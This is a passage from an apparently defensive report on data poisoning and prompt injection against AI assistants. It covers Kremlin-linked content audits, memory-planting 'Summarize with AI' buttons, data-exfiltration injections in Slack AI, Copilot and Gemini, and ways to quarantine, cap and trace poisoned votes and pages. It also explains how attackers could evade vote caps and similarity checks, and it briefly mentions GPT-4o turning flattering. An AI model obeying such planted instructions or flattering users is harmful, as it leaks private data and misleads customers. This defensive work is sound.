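Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with text meant for language models. If grooming worked, they argue, Pravda sites would turn up for all kinds of questions. They add that the network copies material in bulk whether or not other media cover the subject, which doesn't look like a plan to fill data voids.

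Their argument is strong against the idea that 3.6 million articles have shifted chatbots' answers on the war in general, but weaker against narrow attacks. Germain planted his hot dog page on purpose, and it depended entirely on a data void. A data void explains why a search tool picks a page, but not who wrote the page or why. The audit also can't separate the effects of search and training, since a chatbot can repeat a claim from either without citing anything.

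Evidence of intent has grown since then. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Another was a proposal for a Wikipedia-style site in Armenia. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents show what the agency wanted to do, or wanted to be paid for, but not whether any chatbot changed its answers.

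Planted material can also reach assistants through more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia citations and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. A chatbot that excludes the network's own sites could still pick up a claim from an article that cites one of them.

### Results from 2026

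Recent audits report rates from a few percent to about 70 percent, largely because they chose different questions and counted different things. The German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions and found the Pravda network cited as a source in two cases, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 percent refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

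The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream media had hardly covered. Of 128 answers from each model on contested claims, 70 percent of Claude's and 71 percent of Mistral's repeated contested or false claims from sites directed by or aligned with the Kremlin.

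| Audit | Questions about | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, in three styles | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 claims, common and obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NDR, 2026 | 30 questions | Citing the Pravda network | 2 of 30 |
| Demos, 2026 | One front organisation's claims | Supporting or strengthening them | About 17% |
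| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | Subjects with almost no mainstream coverage | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |

These figures don't form a trend. The difference between 5 percent in April 2025 and 70 percent in the October study doesn't show that chatbots became far easier to mislead, because the October study targeted subjects on which they were likely to fail. It also counted contested claims, some of which might be true. The results are consistent with data voids making capture easier, but the best-controlled evidence for that is still the 2025 academic audit, which tested common and obscure claims on the same chatbots on the same day.

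Claude rejected the hot dog claim in Germain's test but did badly in the October study. The two used different versions of Claude and covered different subjects, so the results don't conflict, but Claude's success in Germain's test doesn't reliably predict how it handles planted material in general.

Some audits count any state source, whether or not its claim is false. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 results each for questions in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each for German and French. Questions about peace talks led to twice as many of these citations as questions about Ukrainian refugees. An answer may properly cite a state news agency for what a Russian official said, so these rates measure exposure to the sources, not success in spreading falsehoods.

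### A false death in a search summary

In 2026 the AI summary in DuckDuckGo's search engine repeated a false story that Donald Trump had died. The OECD's incident record attributes the story to data poisoning on Reddit. Unlike Germain's page, the story was about one of the most heavily covered people in the world, so an AI summary can repeat a falsehood about a person even when there are many good sources on them.

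A new rumour can have its own data void. News sites report what a president did today, which implies that he is alive, but they don't normally publish an article saying so. A search for his death may therefore match posts announcing it more closely than it matches the day's news. This would explain the error, but it is an inference from how retrieval works, not a finding about DuckDuckGo's system. The void should close quickly for someone so prominent, because journalists soon report on the rumour, but a false claim about a small company's refunds could go uncorrected for months.

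The incident is stronger evidence that planted text can reach the public than a laboratory success rate is, because nobody set up the search tool to help the attacker. However, it doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed, because those that failed to change an answer would not appear in an incident record.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Companies have also tried to influence what assistants remember about them. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 real businesses, meant to plant recommendations in users' saved memories. The businesses worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

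The usual entry point was a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations, even after the visitor has forgotten the button. Software for building these buttons is freely available, and its makers advertise it as a way to get cited more often.

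In this attack, the instruction arrives through the user's own prompt rather than a planted document. Many defences against indirect prompt injection try to separate the user's instructions from retrieved text, which alone would not catch this attack. The damage is also narrower, because each click affects one person's memory, whereas a poisoned page can affect everyone who asks the question.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and doesn't say how many people clicked or whose assistants' memories changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a business that invests its reserves on a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside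 content, and lets users inspect and delete saved memories.

Microsoft warns that many of these websites have comment sections, and that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust the comments visitors post there.

### Hostile files and messages inside companies

Assistants for businesses search private emails, files and chat messages, and put the retrieved passages into one prompt. A planted document can therefore spread a falsehood, and an instruction hidden in it may also lead the assistant to disclose confidential passages from the same prompt. Security researchers demonstrated such leaks in three widely used products and reported them to the vendors.

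| | Slack AI, 2024 | EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | PromptArmor | Aim Security | Noma Security |
| Entry point | A message in a public channel of the company's workspace | An email from outside | A shared document, calendar invitation or email |
| Possible effect | A link that sent private data to the attacker if the user clicked it | Private data sent out without a click | Data from email, calendars and documents sent out during an ordinary search |
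| Response | Slack released a patch | Microsoft fixed it on its own servers | Google changed how the product works with its retrieval system |
| Real harm shown | None; Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data | None; Microsoft said no customers were affected | None; Noma described a demonstration |

The attacks differ in how much access the attacker needs. The Slack attack required an account in the same workspace, so it was open mainly to employees, invited guests and people who had taken over someone's account. Slack at first replied that the assistant was meant to search public channels, and released its patch after PromptArmor published the problem. For EchoLeak, the attacker needed only to know an employee's email address and send a message to it. The attack worked if the recipient asked Copilot something that led it to retrieve the message, even if they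 had not opened the message or followed a link.

A false wiki page also has to meet that last condition, retrieval. An attacker who doesn't know what an employee will ask can cover many subjects, in one long message or several, so that one of them matches the question. Once the assistant has retrieved the instruction, no honest passage contradicts it, as with POISONCRAFT's fraudulent link.

All three reports show that the weakness existed in a real product, which laboratory experiments on open models can't do, but not how often anyone exploited it. The vendors' statements are reassuring, but they rely on records that could miss an attack, because an assistant's request to load an image or open a link can look like ordinary traffic. The fixes closed only particular routes out of each product. An assistant that can read outsiders' messages, search private files and contact outside servers still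 has everything this kind of attack needs, so a new route between those functions could bring the problem back.

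## Quarantine and untrusted user data in practice

The filters described so far miss some attacks and discard honest material, so the software company also needs to limit the harm from false votes and pages it fails to recognise. It can quarantine new material, keeping votes out of training and pages out of live search until they pass stated checks. It can also keep treating material from users as untrusted after it passes, so that a customer's wiki page could help someone reset a password but could not decide who gets a refund. Measured results support some of the steps below, while others are recommendations or follow from how the attacks work.

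### Holding votes before training

The table lists the steps for votes in the order in which the company would take them.

| Step | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log the account, the model version and the retrieved passages | Recommendation | Storage and some loss of privacy |
| Hold new votes for a fixed time | Recommendation | Slower correction of real faults |
| Limit the votes from each account | Arithmetic; the effect on the model is uncertain | Feedback from active users |
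| Look for coordinated accounts | Ju and colleagues' combined filter cut a classifier's errors from 31% to 12% with ordinary trolls, but raised them from 21% to 28% with subtler ones | Feedback from honest groups who vote alike |
| Have people judge a sample | Paid judgments raised the accuracy of a BlenderBot reward model from 82% to 89.2% | Reviewers' time |
| Train trial models with and without the new votes | Recommendation | Extra training runs |
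| Release in stages and keep the old weights | OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours | Delay and storage |

Holding feedback for four weeks, for example, leaves time for complaints about a false answer to arrive before the model learns from votes for it. That delay matters little to a company that retrains every few months, but it would defeat the purpose of a system like Cursor's, which can release a new version every five hours.

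During the hold, a program can group the votes by subject and look for accounts created at about the same time that used nearly the same prompts and voted the same way. Honest customers sometimes fit this description too. If a billing fault affects one country, customers there may open the help page in the same week and reject the same answer. Deleting their votes would lose feedback the company needs, so it is better to send such a group to a reviewer.

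*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends removing near-duplicates from training data because they can skew a model. Doing the same with votes could help an attacker. Suppose 30 honest customers reject the false refund answer in almost identical exchanges, while an attacker approves six differently worded versions of it. A program that kept one vote from each set of near-duplicates would leave one honest vote against six false ones. Removing near-duplicates only within each account avoids this.

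Reviewers also find more false votes if they sample by subject. Suppose a batch of 50,200 votes contains 200 false ones, all about refunds, and only 30 honest votes on that subject. A random sample of 500 votes would contain two false ones on average, which reviewers could mistake for honest errors. Reviewing that sample would take about 17 hours at two minutes per vote. Ten votes drawn from the refund group would include about nine false ones.

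### Five votes per account

Suppose an attacker uses 40 accounts to cast 100 votes each for the false refund claim, while honest customers cast 50,000 votes on all subjects. The attacker's 4,000 votes are 7.4 percent of the total. If the company trains on at most five votes per account, and this removes few honest votes, the attacker's share falls to 200 votes, or 0.4 percent. The attacker would then need 800 accounts to get 4,000 votes into the training data.

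The cap helps a great deal if an attack's success depends on the share of votes that are poisoned. But if the number of poisoned votes matters more, 200 may still be enough, since Hillel and colleagues used no more than that in most of their experiments. Those experiments don't show what 200 poisoned votes would do among 50,000, so the cap reduces the risk by an unknown amount.

The cap also gives little protection to subjects that few people vote on. If there are 30 honest votes about refunds, 200 false ones still make up 87 percent of the total. Allowing each account one vote per subject would leave 40 false votes, still a majority. For facts that the company decides itself, such as its refund period, it can use answers written by staff instead of training on votes. It would then lose the votes of customers who found a refund answer correct but confusing.

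The cap must apply to all the votes the company trains on. If it applied to each training round separately, five votes from each of the 40 accounts would again add up to 4,000 after 20 rounds. A company that retrained every five hours would reach that total in about four days. The company should also choose each account's five votes at random. An attacker who casts 90 honest votes and 10 false ones per account, to look reliable, would then get an average of half a false vote per account into training, or 20 from all 40 accounts. If the company kept the latest five votes, the attacker could cast the false ones last.

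The NSA recommends tracking where data came from and anonymising sensitive data. With the random account labels suggested earlier, the company could do both and still apply the cap.

### Comparing two trial models

The NSA advises organisations to check a model again each time they add user feedback to it, and to protect that feedback as carefully as other training data. One way to check is to train two models from the same starting weights, one with the new feedback and one without, and compare their answers.

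Benchmark scores are not enough, since they barely changed in Hillel and colleagues' experiments. The company can write one plain test question for each subject that received votes. An attacker who wants to change the answer about refunds will usually vote on refunds, so the test will cover that subject even if nobody at the company had thought of it. The company still needs a fixed set of questions on other subjects, because training can also change answers to questions unlike anything in the batch.

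The model may give a different answer each time, so the company has to ask each question repeatedly. If the new model makes the false claim in 16 percent of its answers, the company has a 3 percent chance of missing it in 20 attempts. If the model makes the claim in 1 percent of its answers, that chance rises to 82 percent, and the company needs about 300 attempts to lower it to 5 percent. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so the company needs a third model, trained like the one without the new votes, to see how much variation is normal.

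The trial should mix the new votes with the ordinary data, include every later training stage, and check both what the model writes and which answers it ranks higher.

If the trial reveals no problems, the company can give the new model to a small group of customers before releasing it to everyone. It should judge the result by more than customer votes, which helped mislead OpenAI before its GPT-4o release. A false claim about a narrow topic may also go unnoticed at this stage. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns refunds for business plans, only about five of the group's first 50,000 conversations would do so.

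### Recording where a page came from

In *RAG security* (February 2026), a practitioner describes teams that spend hours checking users' prompts but accept documents without proper checks because they regard them as internal. The alternative starts with a provenance record of each page's author, date, source and later changes. The record should also contain a hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes whenever the text does.

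Hashes help against an attacker who changes a page after someone has checked it. The NSA calls this split-view poisoning and gives the example of datasets that list expired web addresses. Anyone who buys such an address controls what later users download from it, and an effective attack on one dataset could cost as little as $60. To defend against this, users can compare the hash of the downloaded text with the hash of the approved text and discard the download if the two differ.

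In frontrunning, the attacker instead edits a page just before a scheduled copy, so that the false version enters the dataset before other editors can correct it. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) identified both kinds of timing problem in an open-source RAG chatbot. If the support company indexes its wiki at midnight, a customer could add the refund claim at 11:55 p.m. and remove it in the morning, and the assistant would repeat it all day. NSA recommends copying at random times or freezing edits long enough for review. The company could get a similar result by indexing only versions that have gone unchanged for two days.

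A hash or digital signature does not show that a page's content is true. One reader in the online discussion of a test described below pointed out that an attacker can trick an employee into approving a document, which then carries a legitimate name.

### Trust tiers

A trust tier is a label on a source that determines what its data may be used for. tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026) recommends at least three tiers. Material that staff have written or reviewed is fully trusted. User contributions such as wiki edits and support tickets wait in a staging area for automatic checks, but a person need not read every one. Text from the web and from partners stays untrusted, even when the site looks respectable.

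Full trust for internal material is the weakest part of this scheme. tianpan.co would let the assistant retrieve this material without further safeguards, but staff can make mistakes, lose control of their accounts or paste a customer's claim into an official page. A text's tier should therefore depend on its original source, so that a sentence copied from a support ticket into an internal page keeps the ticket's tier.

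Tiers are most useful when they limit which subjects a source can be used for. The company could allow answers about using the software to draw on customers' pages, but require a staff page for answers about refunds, prices and security settings. The page about year-long refunds would then have no effect on refund answers, whether or not a filter recognised it as false. The drawback is that when a staff page is out of date, the system can't use a customer's correct information instead.

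RAND's *Data Provenance* suggests scoring sources by signals such as citation counts, institutional affiliation and how well a document matches the subject. It relies largely on vendors' material and reports no measurements, and an attacker could exploit both affiliation and subject match. AuthChain, a single-document attack, adds a false endorsement from an institution, so the company should take the affiliation from its own record and never from the text. It also shouldn't treat a close subject match as a reason to trust a document.

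### Testing a page before it goes live

A scan for hidden text comes first because it takes little effort. *Securing RAG Pipelines*, a set of course notes, cites research that found nine ways of poisoning a knowledge base, including invisible text, zero-width characters and instructions in metadata. Many of these survive when a document is split and encoded. A program can compare the text a visitor would see with the text the indexing job extracts, and flag any difference. It would also flag image descriptions written for blind readers, so someone has to review the flagged text.

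The company can then put the new page in a separate index and replay real questions from its logs. For each old question $x$, live search has already calculated $s_k(x)$, the score of the last passage that it kept. A new passage $z$ would be retrieved if

$$\mathrm{score}(x,z) > s_k(x)$$

Checking a page of five passages against 10,000 old questions takes 50,000 simple comparisons, which a computer can do in under a second. The assistant needs to write new answers only for the questions the page would affect.

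In the earlier example of a planted refund page, the fifth passage scored 0.66 and the planted page 0.93, so the replay would show the planted page entering the results and pushing out a page about cancelling subscriptions. It would also show whether the answer changes from 30 days to a year, which a reviewer can check in a minute. If a customer submits five such pages, testing each one separately would show only the loss of the cancellation page, while testing all waiting pages together would show that they also push out the refund policy.

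The replay can miss a page triggered only by a phrase no customer has used yet. It is also less informative about subjects on which the assistant had no answer before, because there is no earlier answer to compare with the new one. Planted pages are especially effective on those subjects, so staff need to check the facts themselves.

Every hold on documents makes some answers outdated. If customers ask 40 questions a day about a feature that has just changed, a seven-day hold on the corrected page produces 280 outdated answers. The company can let staff publish urgent corrections sooner, as long as the same checks run first. While an edit waits, the last approved version should remain live, or an attacker could remove an honest page from search just by editing it.

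### A test of five controls

In March 2026 Amine Raji, who founded the Swedish security consultancy Molntek, published a test of five controls on a small RAG system. The attack used three fabricated documents to make the assistant report false revenue for a company. The documents presented $8.3 million as a corrected figure approved by the finance chief and described the true figure, $24.7 million, as an error. The model also received the document with the true figure, but it usually gave the false one. The approach resembles CorruptRAG's.

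Raji, posting as aminerj, discussed the results on the forum Hacker News in *Document poisoning in RAG systems*. The table also uses daily.dev's *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a summary of the original article.

| Control | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Cleaning the text before indexing | 95% (no effect) |
| Stronger instructions in the prompt | 85% |
| Checking the new documents' vectors before indexing | 20% |
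| All five, including access controls and output monitoring | 10% |

Cleaning the text presumably failed because the false documents contained nothing hidden. The vector check did best because the three documents arrived together and closely resembled one another. It uses vectors the system already calculates and, according to daily.dev, takes about 50 lines of code.

These percentages may not apply to the support company. The collection held only five documents before the attack, so the three planted ones made up three-eighths of it. aminerj calls this the best case for the attacker and expects a larger collection to require proportionally more planted documents. Zou and colleagues' results contradict that expectation, since five texts per question were enough among millions. The attack's success depends on how many honest passages compete for the same question. All the tests also used one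 7-billion-parameter model, and Raji considers the remaining 10 percent a lower bound because denser documents might make contradictions harder for the model to detect.

A small collection also makes the vector check look better. One reader objected that the check would have to compare each new passage with everything already stored, and that honest documents often overlap. The number of comparisons is the less serious problem, because vector databases can find the nearest passages without examining all of them. Overlap is a direct problem for a help wiki with dozens of pages about refunds. If the check flagged every page that resembled an existing one, reviewers would soon have a long queue. An attacker could avoid a check that flagged only groups of new pages by submitting one page a week.

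The result is compatible with the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which perplexity and vector-length filters failed, because Raji's check instead looked for similar documents arriving together. But the evidence for the check comes from one attack on a tiny collection.

### Handling a page after approval

The assistant should retrieve only documents that the user asking the question may read. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the open security community OWASP, recommends building these permissions into the vector store. Permissions copied into the store can lag behind the originals, so an employee who has lost access to a file might still get its contents from the assistant. *Securing RAG Pipelines* relays advice from Amazon's cloud service to check permissions in the source system for each question, which adds a request to each search.

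Read permissions protect secrets but do not stop false claims, since every customer may read the planted refund page. They also would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read both the attacker's email and the confidential files. A stricter rule would keep confidential files out of any prompt that contains an outsider's text, or prevent the assistant from contacting outside servers in such cases. The assistant could then compare a supplier's email with a private contract only if someone approved an exception.

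The assistant can also mark retrieved text as data. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* advises developers to put a long random string before and after any untrusted text, and to explain in the prompt what the strings mean. The string is new for every prompt, so an attacker can't know how to close the enclosure inside the document and add an instruction after it, as they could with fixed quotation marks. Salesforce also suggests repeating the developer's instructions after the untrusted text.

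Marking a document as data takes little effort, but it does not force the model to treat it that way. The instructions and the document still reach the model as one stretch of text, as aminerj and several readers noted, and stronger instructions in Raji's test lowered the attack's success rate by only ten points. Marking also helps more against hidden instructions than against false claims, because a false sentence about year-long refunds is still false when the assistant treats it as data.

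Finally, the company should log which passages went into each answer. OWASP recommends detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter afterwards. These logs help detect unusual activity and trace complaints, but they also create a record of what customers asked.

### Where official guidance differs

The guidance from government agencies, OWASP and RAND overlaps a good deal on provenance but much less on votes.

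| Guidance | On user feedback | On documents |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, 2025 | Protect it like training data and recheck the model | Signed records, hashes, edit freezes, removal of duplicates |
| OWASP, vector entry, 2025 | Outside its subject | Verified sources, access tags, unalterable logs, scans for hidden text |
| RAND | No separate procedure for votes | Source scores, metadata, hashes, signatures, trust filters |

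OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines poisoning as manipulating pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data, which covers both training and retrieval. In *LLM08*, OWASP advises accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. Taken literally, that would stop customers from contributing to the help wiki. A staging area would let them keep contributing, but it requires more checking.

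Much of the NSA's advice concerns tampering. The agency recommends that organisations keep a signed, append-only record of every change, and that they abort training and audit the database if its certificate fails a check. These measures would make it hard for an intruder or dishonest employee to reverse labels undetected, but they wouldn't catch a customer who clicks thumbs-up on a falsehood, because the database would correctly record a vote the customer cast.

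The NSA also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison, provided there are few poisoned samples. The experiments by Souly and colleagues and in *Homeopathic Learning* give reason to doubt that this works against narrow attacks. More honest votes about refunds might still help against a false refund claim. The advice has better support in retrieval, where Zhang and colleagues found that extra texts with the correct answer reduced the effect of most attacks.

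The NSA also advises treating gradual changes in a model as probable drift, meaning that its users or their questions have changed, and abrupt changes as more likely signs of an attack. However, GPT-4o became noticeably more flattering within days, with no known attacker. A patient attacker could also spread false votes over months and affect only one subject, so the company's overall measurements would hardly change.

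In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for LLM applications, for which contributors compared experts' judgments with thousands of real incidents. The new edition extends the list's cross-references to other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and those of the US standards institute NIST. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists data and model poisoning fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, each is one place lower than in 2025, and the scope of the vector entry has not changed.

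The lower rankings don't show that poisoning has become less dangerous. Excessive agency, the risk from giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third and pushed other entries down. Incident records also probably undercount poisoned votes.

### Recovering from an attack

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant promised a refund after six months. Staff use the retrieval log to trace the answer to the planted page. They can remove all the page's passages from the live index at once, but they must also block the page at its source, or the next indexing job will bring it back. They then look for near-copies, other pages from the same account, and saved answers or assistant memories that contain the claim. Finally, they rerun the affected questions to check whether the false answer is gone and use the log to identify customers who received it.

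NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete older material from an append-only database, although deletion seems to conflict with keeping such a record. If a page is poisoned, the company can remove its text from search but keep the entry showing who added it and when, and mark that entry as withdrawn.

The log also lets the company find any customer votes on answers that used the planted page and set them aside before the next training run. Without a record of the passages, the company couldn't tell an approval of the false refund answer from any other vote.

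Recovery takes longer once a model has trained on false votes. Suppose the false votes arrived in the seventh batch and the company discovers them after training on the ninth. The last unaffected model is the one trained on the sixth, and the company can put it back into service quickly if it kept the weights. The company then has to retrain on the three later batches without the false votes, or lose everything honest customers contributed in them.

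The eighth and ninth batches need checking even if the attacker never voted again. By then the model may have been telling customers about year-long refunds, and some of them will have believed it and clicked thumbs-up. Those customers voted in good faith, but their votes support the same falsehood. If reviewers can't separate good votes from bad ones, the safest course is to leave out every vote on refunds from all three batches and supply answers written by staff.

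Further training on correct answers is faster than starting again from old weights. For measured biases, NSA suggests using reinforcement learning to "undo" some of the effect. After poisoning, further training is risky because it may only suppress the planted behaviour, as it did in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. A corrected standing instruction stating the 30-day limit can take effect the same day and stay in place while the company retrains the model and repeats the questions that exposed the problem.
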